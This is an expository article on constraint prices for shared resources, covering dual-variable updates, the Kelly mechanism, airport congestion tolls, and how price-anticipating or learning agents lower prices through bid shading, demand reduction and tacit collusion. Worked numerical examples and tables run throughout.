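# Strategic manipulation of shared constraint prices by learning agents

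## How a shared constraint gets a price

A shared constraint is a limit on the total that several agents use, or on the total cost they cause. Ten research groups may draw on one pool of graphics processors, many data streams may run over one network link, or a team of robots may work under one allowance for collisions. No agent has an individual limit. A common way to keep the total within the limit is to set a constraint price, a number that rises when the agents together exceed the limit and falls when they stay below it. Agents that learn from experience may discover that their behaviour moves this price and use that to their advantage.

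Engineers borrowed the method from economics. In *Rate control for communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) analysed traffic-control algorithms, including one class that works through such prices. The base fee of the Ethereum blockchain similarly rises and falls with use. More recent work applies the idea to language models. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses it to divide a single budget of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) among many queries, and *ZEBRA* (2026) uses it to divide a single budget among the phases of a job that several language-model agents carry out.

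### The Lagrangian and the right price

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a resource with a capacity of 10 units per round. A gets utility 6 ln x_A from using x_A units, and B gets 4 ln x_B from x_B units. Each further unit is worth less than the one before, with A's next unit worth about 6/x_A and B's about 4/x_B. A planner who wants the largest total utility maximises 6 ln x_A + 4 ln x_B while keeping x_A + x_B at or below 10.

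The Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, moves the limit into the objective and puts a price λ on every unit above it:

L = 6 ln x_A + 4 ln x_B − λ(x_A + x_B − 10)

Rearranging the terms gives

L = (6 ln x_A − λx_A) + (4 ln x_B − λx_B) + 10λ

For any given λ, the first bracket depends only on A's use and the second only on B's. If each agent pays λ per unit and considers only its own payoff, it maximises its own bracket, and the two selfish choices together maximise L. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same separation to decide how much computation each input to a language model should get. At λ = 0, every input gets the maximum. As λ rises, the easiest inputs are the first to get smaller budgets.

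A and B each buy until their next unit is worth λ, so A demands 6/λ and B demands 4/λ. Together they demand 10/λ, which equals the capacity of 10 only when λ = 1. At that price A takes 6 units and B takes 4, and no other division of the 10 units gives a higher total utility. If each took 5, A's next unit would be worth 1.2 and B's last one about 0.8, so shifting some of the resource to A would raise the total. Total utility is 16.09 at the equal split and 16.30 at 6 and 4.

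The constraint price λ is also called the dual variable, Lagrange multiplier or shadow price. The name "shadow price" refers to what λ measures, the value of loosening the limit slightly. Raising the limit from 10 units to 11 would increase the best achievable total utility by 0.95, close to the price of 1.

Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, sets out the general result, which he credits to Frank Kelly. When users treat the price as given and have concave utilities (each further unit is worth no more than the last), there is a price at which their separate choices use all the capacity and maximise total utility. Without concavity, such a price may not exist. Johari's counterexample is a telephone call that is worthless below a minimum data rate and gains no value above it. If two users each need 7 units for such a call and the capacity is 10,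 they request 14 units in total when the price is low and none when it is high, and no price makes them request exactly 10.

### The update rule

Solving for λ = 1 required both utility functions. A planner who has them, or can estimate them, may compute the price in advance: *ZEBRA* first estimates how much each phase would gain from more budget and then searches for λ before the work starts. The operator of a network or a computing cluster usually observes only how much the agents use, and so has to find the price by adjustment:

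λ(t+1) = max(0, λ(t) + η · (total use in round t − capacity))

Here t counts rounds, and the step size η sets how far the price moves per unit of over- or underuse. In the lecture slides *Dual Decomposition*, Tibshirani describes the rule as raising the price of an overused resource, lowering the price of an underused one, and never letting a price go negative. An algorithm that alternates between choosing actions at the current price and updating the price in this way from the resulting use is a primal-dual method.

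One round goes as follows. Let the price start at 0.5 and let η be 0.02. A demands 6/0.5 = 12 units and B demands 4/0.5 = 8, so total use is 20, which is 10 above capacity. The rule adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the price for the next round is 0.7. The first four rounds look like this:

| Round | Price | A's use | B's use | Excess over 10 | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.700 |
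| 2 | 0.700 | 8.57 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 7.64 | 5.09 | 2.73 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 7.14 | 4.76 | 1.90 | 0.878 |

The price continues towards 1, and once it is near, each round closes about a fifth of the remaining gap. A large step size can prevent this convergence. With η = 0.3, the same start gives prices of 0.5, 3.5, 1.36, 0.57 and 2.85, and the price keeps oscillating. More generally, Bickson, Tock and colleagues (2009) state in *Distributed Large Scale Network Utility Maximization* that use and price converge to their optimal values if the step size is small enough and the utilities are smooth and strictly concave.

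A small step size also has a drawback, because more overuse accumulates before the price settles. Each unit of excess use adds η to the price, so raising the price from 0.5 to 1 takes 0.5/0.02 = 25 units of overuse, or 2.5 times the capacity of one round. Boyd notes in *Decomposition Applications* that use can exceed the limit, and often does, until the price has settled. Where the limit is physical, he suggests scaling everyone's use down in proportion, which in round 1 would cut 12 and 8 to 6 and 4. This remedy doesn't work for harms such as collisions, which an operator can't scale down after they happen.

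Low and Lapsley derived this rule for network links in *Optimization Flow Control—I* (1999) and tested it on a network of two computers, where prices and data rates closely followed the theoretical values. Karbowski later found two errors that leave their convergence proofs incomplete, described in *Errors in Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"* (2002). The rule is still a textbook method.

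### Who sets the price, and why

The price-setter may be a network operator, a market operator, a blockchain protocol or the algorithm that trains a team of robots. Johari calls this party the resource manager. Its aim is an efficient allocation, meaning the one with the highest total utility the capacity allows. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) describes a planner with the same aim who must also keep within long-run limits on budgets, staffing or emissions. Both set prices to steer use rather than to raise revenue, so their prices would differ from those of a profit-seeking seller.

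Low and Lapsley add that an operator may charge users the price or use it only as a control signal to guide how fast their software sends data. If it is only a control signal, users need some other incentive to respond honestly, because ignoring it carries no penalty.

The update rule depends only on the agents' total use of the resource. Johari considers this anonymity an advantage of a single price, because a large system cannot easily treat each user separately. Anonymity also means that a fall in total use changes the price by the same amount whether an agent needed less or held back to lower the price.

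### Paying for one's own use, or for the group's excess

Two arrangements use the same λ and the same update rule. In the first, each agent's payoff drops by λ times its own use, so A's payoff is 6 ln x_A − λx_A. In the second, it drops by λ times the group's excess over the limit of 10, so A's payoff is 6 ln x_A − λ(x_A + x_B − 10). Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a common environment, often uses the second. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), for example, uses the team's reward minus λ times the amount by which the team's cost exceeds its budget.

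If λ is fixed, A demands 6/λ under both arrangements, because one more unit adds λ to A's charge or penalty either way. The amount of money or reward each agent loses does differ. At a price of 0.5, A uses 12 units and B uses 8, so own-use charges are 6 for A and 4 for B, while the group penalty is 5 for each. At the right price of 1, own-use charges are still 6 and 4, but the group penalty is zero.

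This changes how much an agent gains from a lower price. Under own-use charges, A saves 0.06 for every 0.01 drop in the price when it uses 6 units. Under the group penalty, A saves nothing when total use is exactly at the limit, because the price multiplies only the excess, which is zero. But the group penalty makes A's reward depend on B's use. If B uses one unit less, A's reward rises by λ even if A changes nothing. A learner also gets a poor signal of its own part in a violation, which is the problem Zheng and colleagues set out to solve.

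### Price-taking, price-anticipating and equilibrium

So far A and B have been price-taking agents, which treat λ as unaffected by their own behaviour. A price-anticipating agent accounts for how its behaviour changes λ. Johari's efficiency result covers only price-taking agents. He considers price-taking plausible when an enormous number of users each take a tiny share of the resource, but doubtful when a few service providers or power companies compete.

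Once agents anticipate the price, they are playing a game, and the usual prediction of its outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A game with a shared constraint can have many equilibria when nobody sets a common price. Suppose the limit of 10 units is hard and use is free. If A takes 8 units and B takes 2, neither can take more and neither wants less, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for A to take 3 and B to take 7. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (2019) describes such outcomes by giving each player its own multiplier. At 8 and 2, the multipliers are 0.75 for A and 2 for B. If both players must have the same multiplier, the only equilibrium is 6 for A and 4 for B. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) compares equal multipliers to a uniform-price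 auction and unequal multipliers to price discrimination.

A Nash equilibrium doesn't specify how agents would reach it, and Johari notes that it assumes they know a good deal. Both concerns matter more when the agents start out ignorant and learn.

Under the update rule, use in this round changes the price only from the next round on, so an agent benefits from manipulating the price only if it values later payoffs. The discount factor γ is the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later, from 0 (only the current round counts) to 1 (later rounds count as much as the current one). At γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes next round and as 0.35 if it comes ten rounds from now. At γ = 0, even a large agent has no reason to influence future prices.

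### Agents that learn

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour based on the payoffs it has received. Four kinds matter for constraint prices.

- Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run discounted payoff of each action in each situation. It corrects the estimate after every round and mostly picks the action that scores highest, with occasional experiments.
- Policy-gradient methods work on a rule that gives each action a probability. They nudge the rule's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward.
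- No-regret learning shifts towards actions that would have done well so far. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight, and these algorithms guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.
- Language-model agents read the goal, the rules and a record of past rounds as text and write out their next action. They can adapt to that record without any retraining.

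The programmer of such an agent specifies a payoff and a set of possible actions, but nothing about how the price is updated. Suppose a Q-learning agent uses less than would maximize its immediate payoff in one round, and prices are then lower for several rounds. Its estimate of the value of using less rises, so it chooses that action more often. The agent needs no model of the price, but it must try the action often enough and have a discount factor high enough for the later savings to affect its estimate. Ordinary no-regret learning is a partial exception because it evaluates alternative actions at the prices that actually occurred, which leaves out the effect of those actions on prices.

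Dai and colleagues observed this kind of discovery in simulation. Q-learning agents played a 1,000-round game over 1,000 training trials against a planner running a standard primal-dual method. Each round, the planner gave one indivisible resource to one agent based on the values the agents reported. The agents learned to misreport their values, and the resource went to the wrong agents often enough to lower total welfare. These agents submitted reports, while A and B choose how much to use, but both affect the price in a similar way. A report affects who gets the resource, the allocation determines consumption, and consumption moves the price.

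### Gaming, free-riding and collusion

An agent games the update rule when it changes its use or its reports now to shift the price later, and it can do this alone. In the example, each unit that A holds back lowers the next price by 0.02 for both A and B.

Free-riding means leaving other agents to make the sacrifices that keep the shared constraint satisfied. For example, suppose the group penalty has a price of 0.5 per unit, and A uses 12 units while B uses 8. If B cuts its use to 3 units, the penalty on each agent falls by 2.5. B loses 3.9 in utility by using less, so it ends up worse off, while A gets the same reduction in penalty without giving up anything.

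Collusion is coordination that raises the agents' joint profit at the expense of someone else. It is tacit when it arises without agreement or communication. The update rule allows tacit collusion because the price stays the same whenever total use equals capacity, even if that price is low. Suppose A and B pay for their own use and take 6 and 4 units at a price of 0.5. Their total use equals capacity, so the price stays at 0.5. The allocation is still efficient and within the limit, but together the agents pay 5 per round instead of 10. Each has an incentive to deviate. A would gain about 1.2 by taking 12 units for one round, but this would raise the next price to 0.62.

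## Large users who know that their own demand moves the price

In many price-setting schemes, the operator collects everyone's requests, computes a price from them and charges it in the same round, without the one-round delay of the update rule. A large user can then profit from a lower price immediately, even at γ = 0 and without help from others.

### Bidding money for shares

The best-studied scheme of this type is the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed for communication networks. Each agent bids an amount of money w. The operator divides the sum of the bids by the capacity C to get the price per unit, and each agent receives as many units as its bid buys:

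λ = (sum of all bids) / C, and x = w / λ

Shares are therefore proportional to bids, and total use always equals capacity. If A bids 6 and B bids 4 for the 10 units in the earlier example, the price is 1, A gets 6 units and B gets 4. This is the efficient allocation, and the operator reaches it without knowing either user's utility function.

Whether A and B really bid 6 and 4 depends on what they believe about the price. Write U'(x) for the value of an agent's next unit when it already has x. A price-taking agent reckons that one more unit of money buys 1/λ units of the resource, worth U'(x)/λ. It raises its bid until that gain equals the money spent:

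U'(x) = λ

A price-anticipating agent knows that its own bid is part of the sum that sets λ. If the other agents bid W in total, it receives x = C·w/(w + W). Differentiating with respect to w gives C·W/(w + W)², which equals (1/λ)(1 − x/C). One more unit of money therefore buys less than 1/λ, because it also raises the price of everything the agent was already buying. The condition becomes

U'(x)(1 − x/C) = λ

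An agent with 1% of the resource behaves as if its next unit were worth 1% less than it is. The discount is 50% for an agent with half the resource.

Suppose A considers cutting its bid from 6 to 5 while B stays at 4. As a price-taker, A expects to drop to 5 units and lose 1.09 in utility, which is more than the 1 it saves. In fact the price falls to 0.9 and A keeps 5.56 units, so it loses only 0.46. The cut pays. B can reason the same way, and the two end up at the Nash equilibrium in the right-hand column:

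| | Both price-taking | Both price-anticipating |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| A's bid | 6.00 | 2.70 |
| B's bid | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| A's units | 6.00 | 5.51 |
| B's units | 4.00 | 4.49 |
| Total utility | 16.30 | 16.25 |
| Operator's revenue | 10.00 | 4.90 |

The operator loses half its revenue, and both agents gain. A's payoff net of payment rises from 4.75 to 7.54, and B's from 1.55 to 3.81. Total utility hardly changes, because A and B have similar shares and so discount their values by similar fractions. If their shares were exactly equal, the discounts would cancel and the allocation would be efficient, but the price would still be lower.

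Johari proves that the price is always strictly lower when users anticipate their effect on it, and that it can fall almost to zero. If one user values each unit at 1 and the only other user values it at 0.01, the price falls from 1 to about 0.0099. He also presents a theorem by Bruce Hajek and Ganesh Gopalakrishnan that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium whenever at least two users compete. A single user has no best bid, because any positive bid wins the whole resource, and a smaller one would too.

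### How much welfare a large user can destroy

An operator that uses the price only to steer demand still cares about welfare, the total utility of the users, though it may not mind losing revenue. Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that welfare at the equilibrium of the Kelly mechanism is at least 3/4 of the maximum if utilities are concave, increasing and never negative.

The following example can come arbitrarily close to that bound. Let the capacity be 1. One large user values each unit at 1, and many small users value each unit at about 1/2. The efficient allocation gives everything to the large user, for a welfare of 1. But a user that holds the whole resource has a discount of 100%, so it cuts its bid until its discounted value, 1 × (1 − x) for a share of x, equals the price. The small users each hold a negligible share, so they bid until the price is about 1/2. The large user therefore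 settles at x = 1/2, the small users take the other half, and welfare is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

*Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2014) gives exact bids for one large user and any number m of small users. Each small user values a unit at m/(2m − 1) and bids 1/(4m), while the large user bids 1/4. For every m, the price is 1/2 and the large user gets half of the resource.

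| Small users | Value per unit to a small user | Welfare (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.751 |

Adding users increases the loss here, because the large user's share stays at one half. In Johari's result for large systems, the loss disappears when every user's share shrinks towards zero. The number of users is therefore a poor test of whether an operator can rely on price-taking, and the largest user's share is a better one.

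Johari proves in two steps that equilibrium welfare is at least 3/4 of the best achievable welfare. He first replaces each curved utility with the straight line that touches it at the equilibrium. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because the bidding condition depends only on slopes, but the best achievable welfare can only rise relative to equilibrium welfare, so straight lines are the worst case. He then fixes the large user's share at d and looks for the least valuable set of rivals that could hold the rest. These are many tiny users who value a unit at 1 − d, so welfare is d + (1 − d)², which reaches its minimum of 3/4 at d = 1/2.

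Many resources have no hard limit. Delay on a network link, for example, builds up gradually as traffic grows. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018) studies a link whose operator bears a cost that rises with total use and sets the price equal to marginal cost, the cost of carrying one more unit. Efficiency here is measured by surplus, which is total utility minus the operator's cost. At equilibrium, surplus is at least 4√2 − 5 (about 66%) of the maximum, so at most about 34% is lost. The proof requires concave utilities and a marginal cost curve that starts at zero, rises, and never becomes less steep. As the cost curve approaches a hard capacity limit, the worst-case loss returns to 25%.

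In both versions the agents bid money, whereas A and B originally chose how many units to use, which economists call Cournot competition. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, let users choose quantities and charge each unit at marginal cost. A price-anticipating user buys until U'(x) equals the price plus x times the slope of the marginal cost curve. If marginal cost is linear, the efficiency loss is at most 1/3 for any concave utilities.

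The loss reaches its limit when marginal cost equals total use, a large user values units at 1, and a crowd values them at 2/3. The efficient outcome is for the large user to take 1 unit, for a surplus of 1/2. At equilibrium the large user and the crowd each take 1/3 of a unit, for a surplus of 1/3. The loss has no limit if marginal cost is curved instead of straight, and congestion costs often curve sharply upwards near capacity.

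The quantity scheme has an advantage on networks, where one user's data crosses several links, because a user needs to know only the total price of each path. The 25% and 34% limits extend to networks only if users bid separately for every link. Hajek and Sichao Yang showed that the loss can be arbitrarily high if users submit a single bid per path, as in Kelly's original proposal.

An operator can also weaken the incentive to shade bids while keeping one price for everyone. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) describes a scheme in which shares are proportional to each bid raised to the power 1/α, where α lies between 0 and 1. The Kelly mechanism is the case α = 1. With a smaller α, a user who lowers its bid gives up more of the resource for a given price reduction. A user with half the resource discounts its value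 by 50% at α = 1, by 20% at α = 1/4 and by 1% at α = 0.01. The scheme guarantees (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)² of the maximum welfare, which is 75%, 89% and 99% in those three cases.

The improvement ends abruptly at α = 0, where the rule becomes an auction in which the highest bidders split everything. With n agents, the best possible welfare can then be n/2 times the equilibrium welfare. The guarantee for small positive α also applies only to agents who have found the equilibrium.

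### Whether learners find the equilibrium

*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated Kelly mechanism. Each agent knows its own utility and sees the total of the other agents' bids after each round. Most of the results concern utilities of the form a ln x, like A's and B's. An operator has this utility, where a is the number of customers the operator has, when it buys bandwidth from a larger wireless company and wants to balance speed and fairness among its customers.

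The agents follow one of three main rules. Under online gradient descent, an agent shifts its bid slightly in the direction that would have raised its payoff in the last round. Under dual averaging, it adds up these shifts from all past rounds and sets its bid from the sum. Under best response, it plays the bid that would have been best against the others' last bids.

Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that the bids approach the unique Nash equilibrium when every agent uses the same rule, subject to conditions:

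- For gradient descent, the learning steps must shrink over time, though not too fast. The usual schedule, in proportion to 1/√t, just misses the condition.
- For dual averaging with a fixed step, the proof covers the average distance from equilibrium over T rounds, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.
- For best response, the minimum allowed bid must be high enough. With ten agents and a weight of 100, the formula requires a minimum of about 16. In the simulations the minimum was 1 and the bids converged anyway, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

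The simulations ran for 3,000 rounds with budgets of 400. When all agents had a weight of 100, they took the following number of rounds to come very close to equilibrium:

| Agents | Best response | Gradient descent, shrinking step | Gradient descent, fixed step | Dual averaging, fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 37 | 122 | 195 |
| 10 | 7 | 19 | 240 | 311 |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 252 | 330 |

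Dual averaging with a shrinking step did not get that close within 3,000 rounds, although its average payoffs were similar.

These agents reach the price-anticipating equilibrium. A price-taker with a weight of 100 bids 100, but at the Nash equilibrium two agents with the same weight bid about 50 each, halving the operator's revenue without communicating. Ten such agents bid about 90 each.

Whether a no-regret learner manipulates the price within a round depends on what it is designed to hold fixed when it evaluates alternatives to its past bids. These learners manipulate the price because they hold the other agents' bids fixed and recompute the price for every bid they consider, which accounts for their own effect on it. A learner that instead held the recorded price fixed would find a bid of 100 best at any price, and would behave as a price-taker.

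Convergence is less reliable when agents use different rules. Ben Mazziane and colleagues mixed two rules in populations of ten identical agents. When 10% or 80% of agents used best response and the rest used gradient descent or dual averaging, bids settled, but apparently not at the equilibrium. When 90% used best response, the one remaining agent's bids kept oscillating, and its payoff repeatedly fell far below the equilibrium level. In mixtures of gradient descent and dual averaging, bids settled when at least 20% of agents used each rule and oscillated when only 10% of agents used one of them.

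Average payoffs stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the equilibrium value of about 0.655. Best-response agents did slightly better than equilibrium throughout. These experiments used identical agents with logarithmic utilities, so they are weak evidence about a population with one dominant user. No theory yet covers mixed rules.

A weaker guarantee holds even if the bids never converge. Caragiannis and Voudouris prove that once each agent's regret has fallen to zero, expected welfare is at least 1/2 of the maximum. They also show that this method of proof cannot give a higher bound, which leaves open whether welfare can actually fall that low. In experiments with their family of rules with exponent 1/α, Caragiannis and colleagues found that online learners converged to the equilibrium and that lower values of α gave higher welfare.

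### Airlines that delay themselves

Congestion tolls apply a constraint price to traffic. Under such a charge, which economists call a Pigouvian toll, each user pays for the delay that its trip causes. Almost every driver on a road is too small to move the toll, but an airport may have two or three airlines that operate most of the flights, and each is large enough to move it. Part of the delay that a large airline causes also falls on its own aircraft.

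Suppose an airport handles 100 flights in its peak period, and one more flight would cost each of them $50 in delay. The total damage is $5,000. If the airline adding the flight operates 60 of the 100, it bears $3,000 of that damage itself and already has a reason to count it. A toll only has to cover the remaining $2,000. An airline with 5 flights bears $250 and should pay $4,750. In general, an operator with a traffic share s should pay

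toll per flight = (1 − s) × marginal damage

An airline that operates every flight would pay nothing. The same reasoning would apply to a delivery or taxi fleet large enough to delay its own vehicles.

The formula gives the biggest airline the lowest toll. According to ACCESS's *Airport Congestion Management* (2009), a uniform toll comes close to the efficient one where airlines have similar shares, as in Boston. Where one or two airlines dominate, a uniform toll pushes them to shrink too much and small airlines too little.

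All this assumes that airlines take into account, or internalise, the delays they impose on themselves, and economists disagree about whether they do. Jan Brueckner found that, among the 25 busiest US airports, the more concentrated ones had shorter delays, as internalisation would predict. Joseph Daniel has argued in a series of papers that airlines ignore the delays they cause themselves. One of these, *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?* (Daniel and Harback, 2008), used flight times at 27 major US airports to separate the delay that each aircraft imposes on its own airline from the delay it imposes on others. *Do carriers internalize congestion costs?* (Rupp, 2009) examined ten years of on-time records and found no internalisation.

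Competition from small airlines may explain why a dominant airline fails to internalise congestion. If it drops a flight to relieve congestion, a rival may take the slot, leaving the airport just as congested. Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration saw this happen at Chicago O'Hare after persuading United and American to cut flights. The dominant airline then has no reason to count the delays it imposes on its own flights, and the full $5,000 toll is right for every airline.

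In the example, an airport that misjudges whether the airline with 60 flights internalises will set its toll wrong by $3,000. If the airline does internalise and the airport charges it $5,000, it faces a total of $8,000 for damage of $5,000. If it doesn't internalise and the airport charges it $2,000, it faces only $2,000 for the same damage. An airport therefore needs evidence about how its own airlines respond to delay before it charges them different tolls, and national averages can't provide that evidence.

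Rivals also limit price manipulation by buying what a large user gives up. In the example that approaches the 3/4 bound, the large user pushes the price down from 1 to 1/2 but no further, because at 1/2 the crowd buys whatever the large user gives up.

### Airlines that know the toll formula

A correct toll formula can fail once airlines know it. Brueckner and Verhoef (2009), in *Manipulable Congestion Tolls*, point out an inconsistency in earlier work on airport tolls, which assumed that airlines were large enough to notice their own delays and influence fares but unaware that their flights affect the toll. Airlines could learn the formula by watching the toll change with traffic over the years, or the law may require the airport to publish it.

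Suppose two identical airlines each value a flight at $1,200 before congestion, and congestion costs each flight F² dollars, where F is the total number of flights. Total profit is highest at 20 flights, 10 per airline. The correct toll per flight is $400, the delay cost that one more flight imposes on the other airline.

If the airport posts a toll of $400, each airline chooses 10 flights. But the airport may not know what a flight is worth, which would prevent it from computing the optimum. It can instead apply the formula to the traffic it expects and adjust the toll until expected and actual traffic match. If the airlines take the toll as given, this procedure also ends at 20 flights.

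Airlines that know the toll formula fly less to lower the toll. Congestion cost rises more and more steeply with traffic, so each flight an airline removes lowers the toll on all its other flights. The airlines cut back to 18.5 flights in total, and the toll falls to $343. Each airline earns about $4,760 after tolls instead of $4,000. The airport sees nothing wrong, because the toll matches the formula at the traffic it observes.

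Knowing the toll formula does harm only because the congestion cost curve steepens. If the cost rose in a straight line, the toll would depend only on the other airline's flights.

Brueckner and Verhoef's remedy is to publish a rule that still works when airlines exploit it. Each airline pays the whole increase in the other's congestion cost that its flights cause. If the other airline operates f flights and c(F) is the congestion cost per flight, the bill is

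f × [c(F) − c(f)]

Adding the tenth flight then raises the bill by as much as it harms the other airline, and no manoeuvre can separate the two. Payments equal to the harm done to others also underlie more general price rules. For two equal airlines and a cost curve such as F², a common toll per flight works as well, if the airport sets it lower and lets it rise with total traffic. In the example that toll is F²/2. The five arrangements compare as follows:

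| Arrangement | Total flights | Average toll per flight | Toll revenue | Total profit before tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 24.5 | $0 | $0 | $14,697 |
| Toll fixed at $400 | 20 | $400 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Standard formula, known to the airlines | 18.5 | $343 | $6,348 | $15,871 |
| Corrected bill for each airline | 20 | $300 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Corrected common toll | 20 | $200 | $4,000 | $16,000 |

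Manipulation costs less than 1% of total profit in this case, while having no toll costs 8%, so a toll that airlines manipulate can still be much better than none. The corrected rules restore the optimum but bring in less money than the fixed toll. Brueckner and Verhoef note that tolls adjusted for internalisation already fail to cover the cost of an airport's capacity, so the corrected rules would widen the deficit. The airport could make up the difference with lump-sum charges, which don't depend on an airline's own flights and so don't change its incentives.

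When the airlines are unequal, no common toll that depends only on total traffic gives both of them the right incentive at every traffic level. The individual bills still work, but the airport must know each airline's congestion costs. If airlines can also raise fares by flying less, the bill must include a reward for the benefit to passengers and may become a subsidy.

Posting a fixed toll avoids the manipulation if the airport can compute the optimum without the airlines' help. If the airport has to ask the airlines for their operating costs, they can lower the toll by misreporting those costs. An airport that adjusts the toll based on observed use doesn't have to ask, but the toll then depends on how much the airlines choose to fly.

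## Holding back now to lower the price later

Under the update rule, the operator posts λ before the agents choose, so A must use less than it wants in the current round to lower the price it pays per unit from the next round on.

Economists have studied this trade-off in other settings. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed enterprises whose planners base future targets partly on current performance. Good results bring a reward now and a harder target later, so the enterprise has a reason to hold back. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, describe "strategic demand reduction", in which a buyer who knows that the seller tracks its purchases refuses early offers to get cheaper ones later. In *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (2026), a retailer may order less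 than it would like because faster learning about demand can lead to higher wholesale prices. In these two pricing papers, later prices depend on what the seller learns about the buyer or what the wholesaler learns about market demand. A shared constraint price is updated by a fixed formula, which makes the incentive to hold back easier to calculate.

### The cost and the saving

Suppose A is farsighted and pays λ for each unit it uses, while all other agents are price-takers. Demand doesn't fluctuate, and the system is in a steady state, with total use equal to capacity and a constant price. A considers using δ fewer units for one round and then returning to its old level.

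A starts at 6 units and a price of 1, which is its myopic optimum, the best choice for the current round alone. The last unit it buys is worth almost exactly its price, so A loses very little by buying slightly less. With a utility of 6 ln x, A loses about δ²/12 from a small cut of δ units, or about 0.0008 from a cut of 0.1 units.

The cut lowers the next price by ηδ. With η = 0.02, the price falls by 0.002, which saves A 0.012 on its 6 units in the next round. At γ = 0.9, this one saving is worth about 13 times the loss. The saving grows in proportion to δ and the loss in proportion to δ², so a small enough cut benefits A whenever γ is above zero.

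The saving also lasts for more than one round. The price recovers only because the other agents respond to it by buying more. Let R be the fall in their total demand per unit rise in price. B demands 4/λ, so R is 4/λ², or 4 at a price of 1. When the price is 0.002 too low, B buys 0.008 units more and the rule adds back 0.02 × 0.008 = 0.00016. Each round therefore closes 8% of the gap, and in general a fraction ηR. In the k-th round after the cut, the price is still lower by

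ηδ(1 − ηR)^(k−1)

A saves this amount on each of its x units, and it discounts the saving by γ^k. Adding up all later rounds gives

total saving = xηδ · [γ + γ²(1 − ηR) + γ³(1 − ηR)² + …] = γηxδ / (1 − γ + γηR)

For the cut of 0.1 units the total is 0.063, about 75 times the loss.

A will therefore not stay at 6 units. As its regular use falls, its next unit becomes worth more than the price, and each further unit held back costs u'(x) − λ, where u'(x) is the value of the next unit. A stops where that cost equals the saving per unit:

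u'(x) − λ = γηx / (1 − γ + γηR)

A price-taker would set the left side to zero. A farsighted agent leaves a gap, which widens with its own use x because a large buyer saves on more units when the price falls. The gap narrows as R rises, because more responsive rivals bid the price back up sooner. If rivals didn't respond at all, R would be zero and a single cut in use would lower the price permanently. The right side would then grow without limit as γ approached 1.

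The condition guarantees only that A cannot gain from small changes in its use. A might still gain from larger changes, such as alternating between high and low use. If B is farsighted too, its demand would no longer be 4/λ, so the condition would need a new value of R.

### What A gains in the example

In a steady state, A's use and B's demand must add up to 10, so x = 10 − 4/λ. Together with the condition, this fixes both the price and A's use:

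| Discount factor γ | Step size η | A's use | Price | A's payoff after paying | B's payoff after paying | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 6.00 | 1.000 | 4.75 | 1.55 | 16.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 5.77 | 0.945 | 5.07 | 1.77 | 16.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 4.96 | 0.793 | 5.67 | 2.47 | 16.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 4.93 | 0.789 | 5.68 | 2.50 | 16.06 |
| approaching 1 | any | 4.51 | 0.729 | 5.75 | 2.81 | 15.85 |

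We can check the third row by computing both sides of the equation. On the left side, A's next unit at 4.96 units is worth 6/4.96 = 1.21, which is 0.42 above the price. On the right side, R is 4/0.793² = 6.35, so the fraction is 0.0893/0.214, which is also 0.42.

A fully patient A gains 1.00 per round over the myopic outcome. B gains 1.26 without acting strategically, because it gets the same lower price and doesn't have to give up any of the resource. Both gains come from the operator, whose revenue falls from 10 to 7.29. Total utility falls by 0.44, because B ends up with units that A values more. The constraint holds throughout, with total use at exactly 10, so an operator that only monitors total use against the limit would find nothing wrong.

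The step size has no effect in the last row. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes

u'(x) − λ = x/R

With a larger η, each cut lowers the price more at first, but the price recovers proportionally faster. A cut of 0.1 units from the myopic optimum reduces the price by a total of 0.1/4 = 0.025 over all later rounds. With η = 0.02, the reduction starts at 0.002 and fades by 8% per round. With η = 0.002, it starts at 0.0002 and fades by 0.8% per round. The total is the same for either η, so an agent that doesn't discount is indifferent between them.

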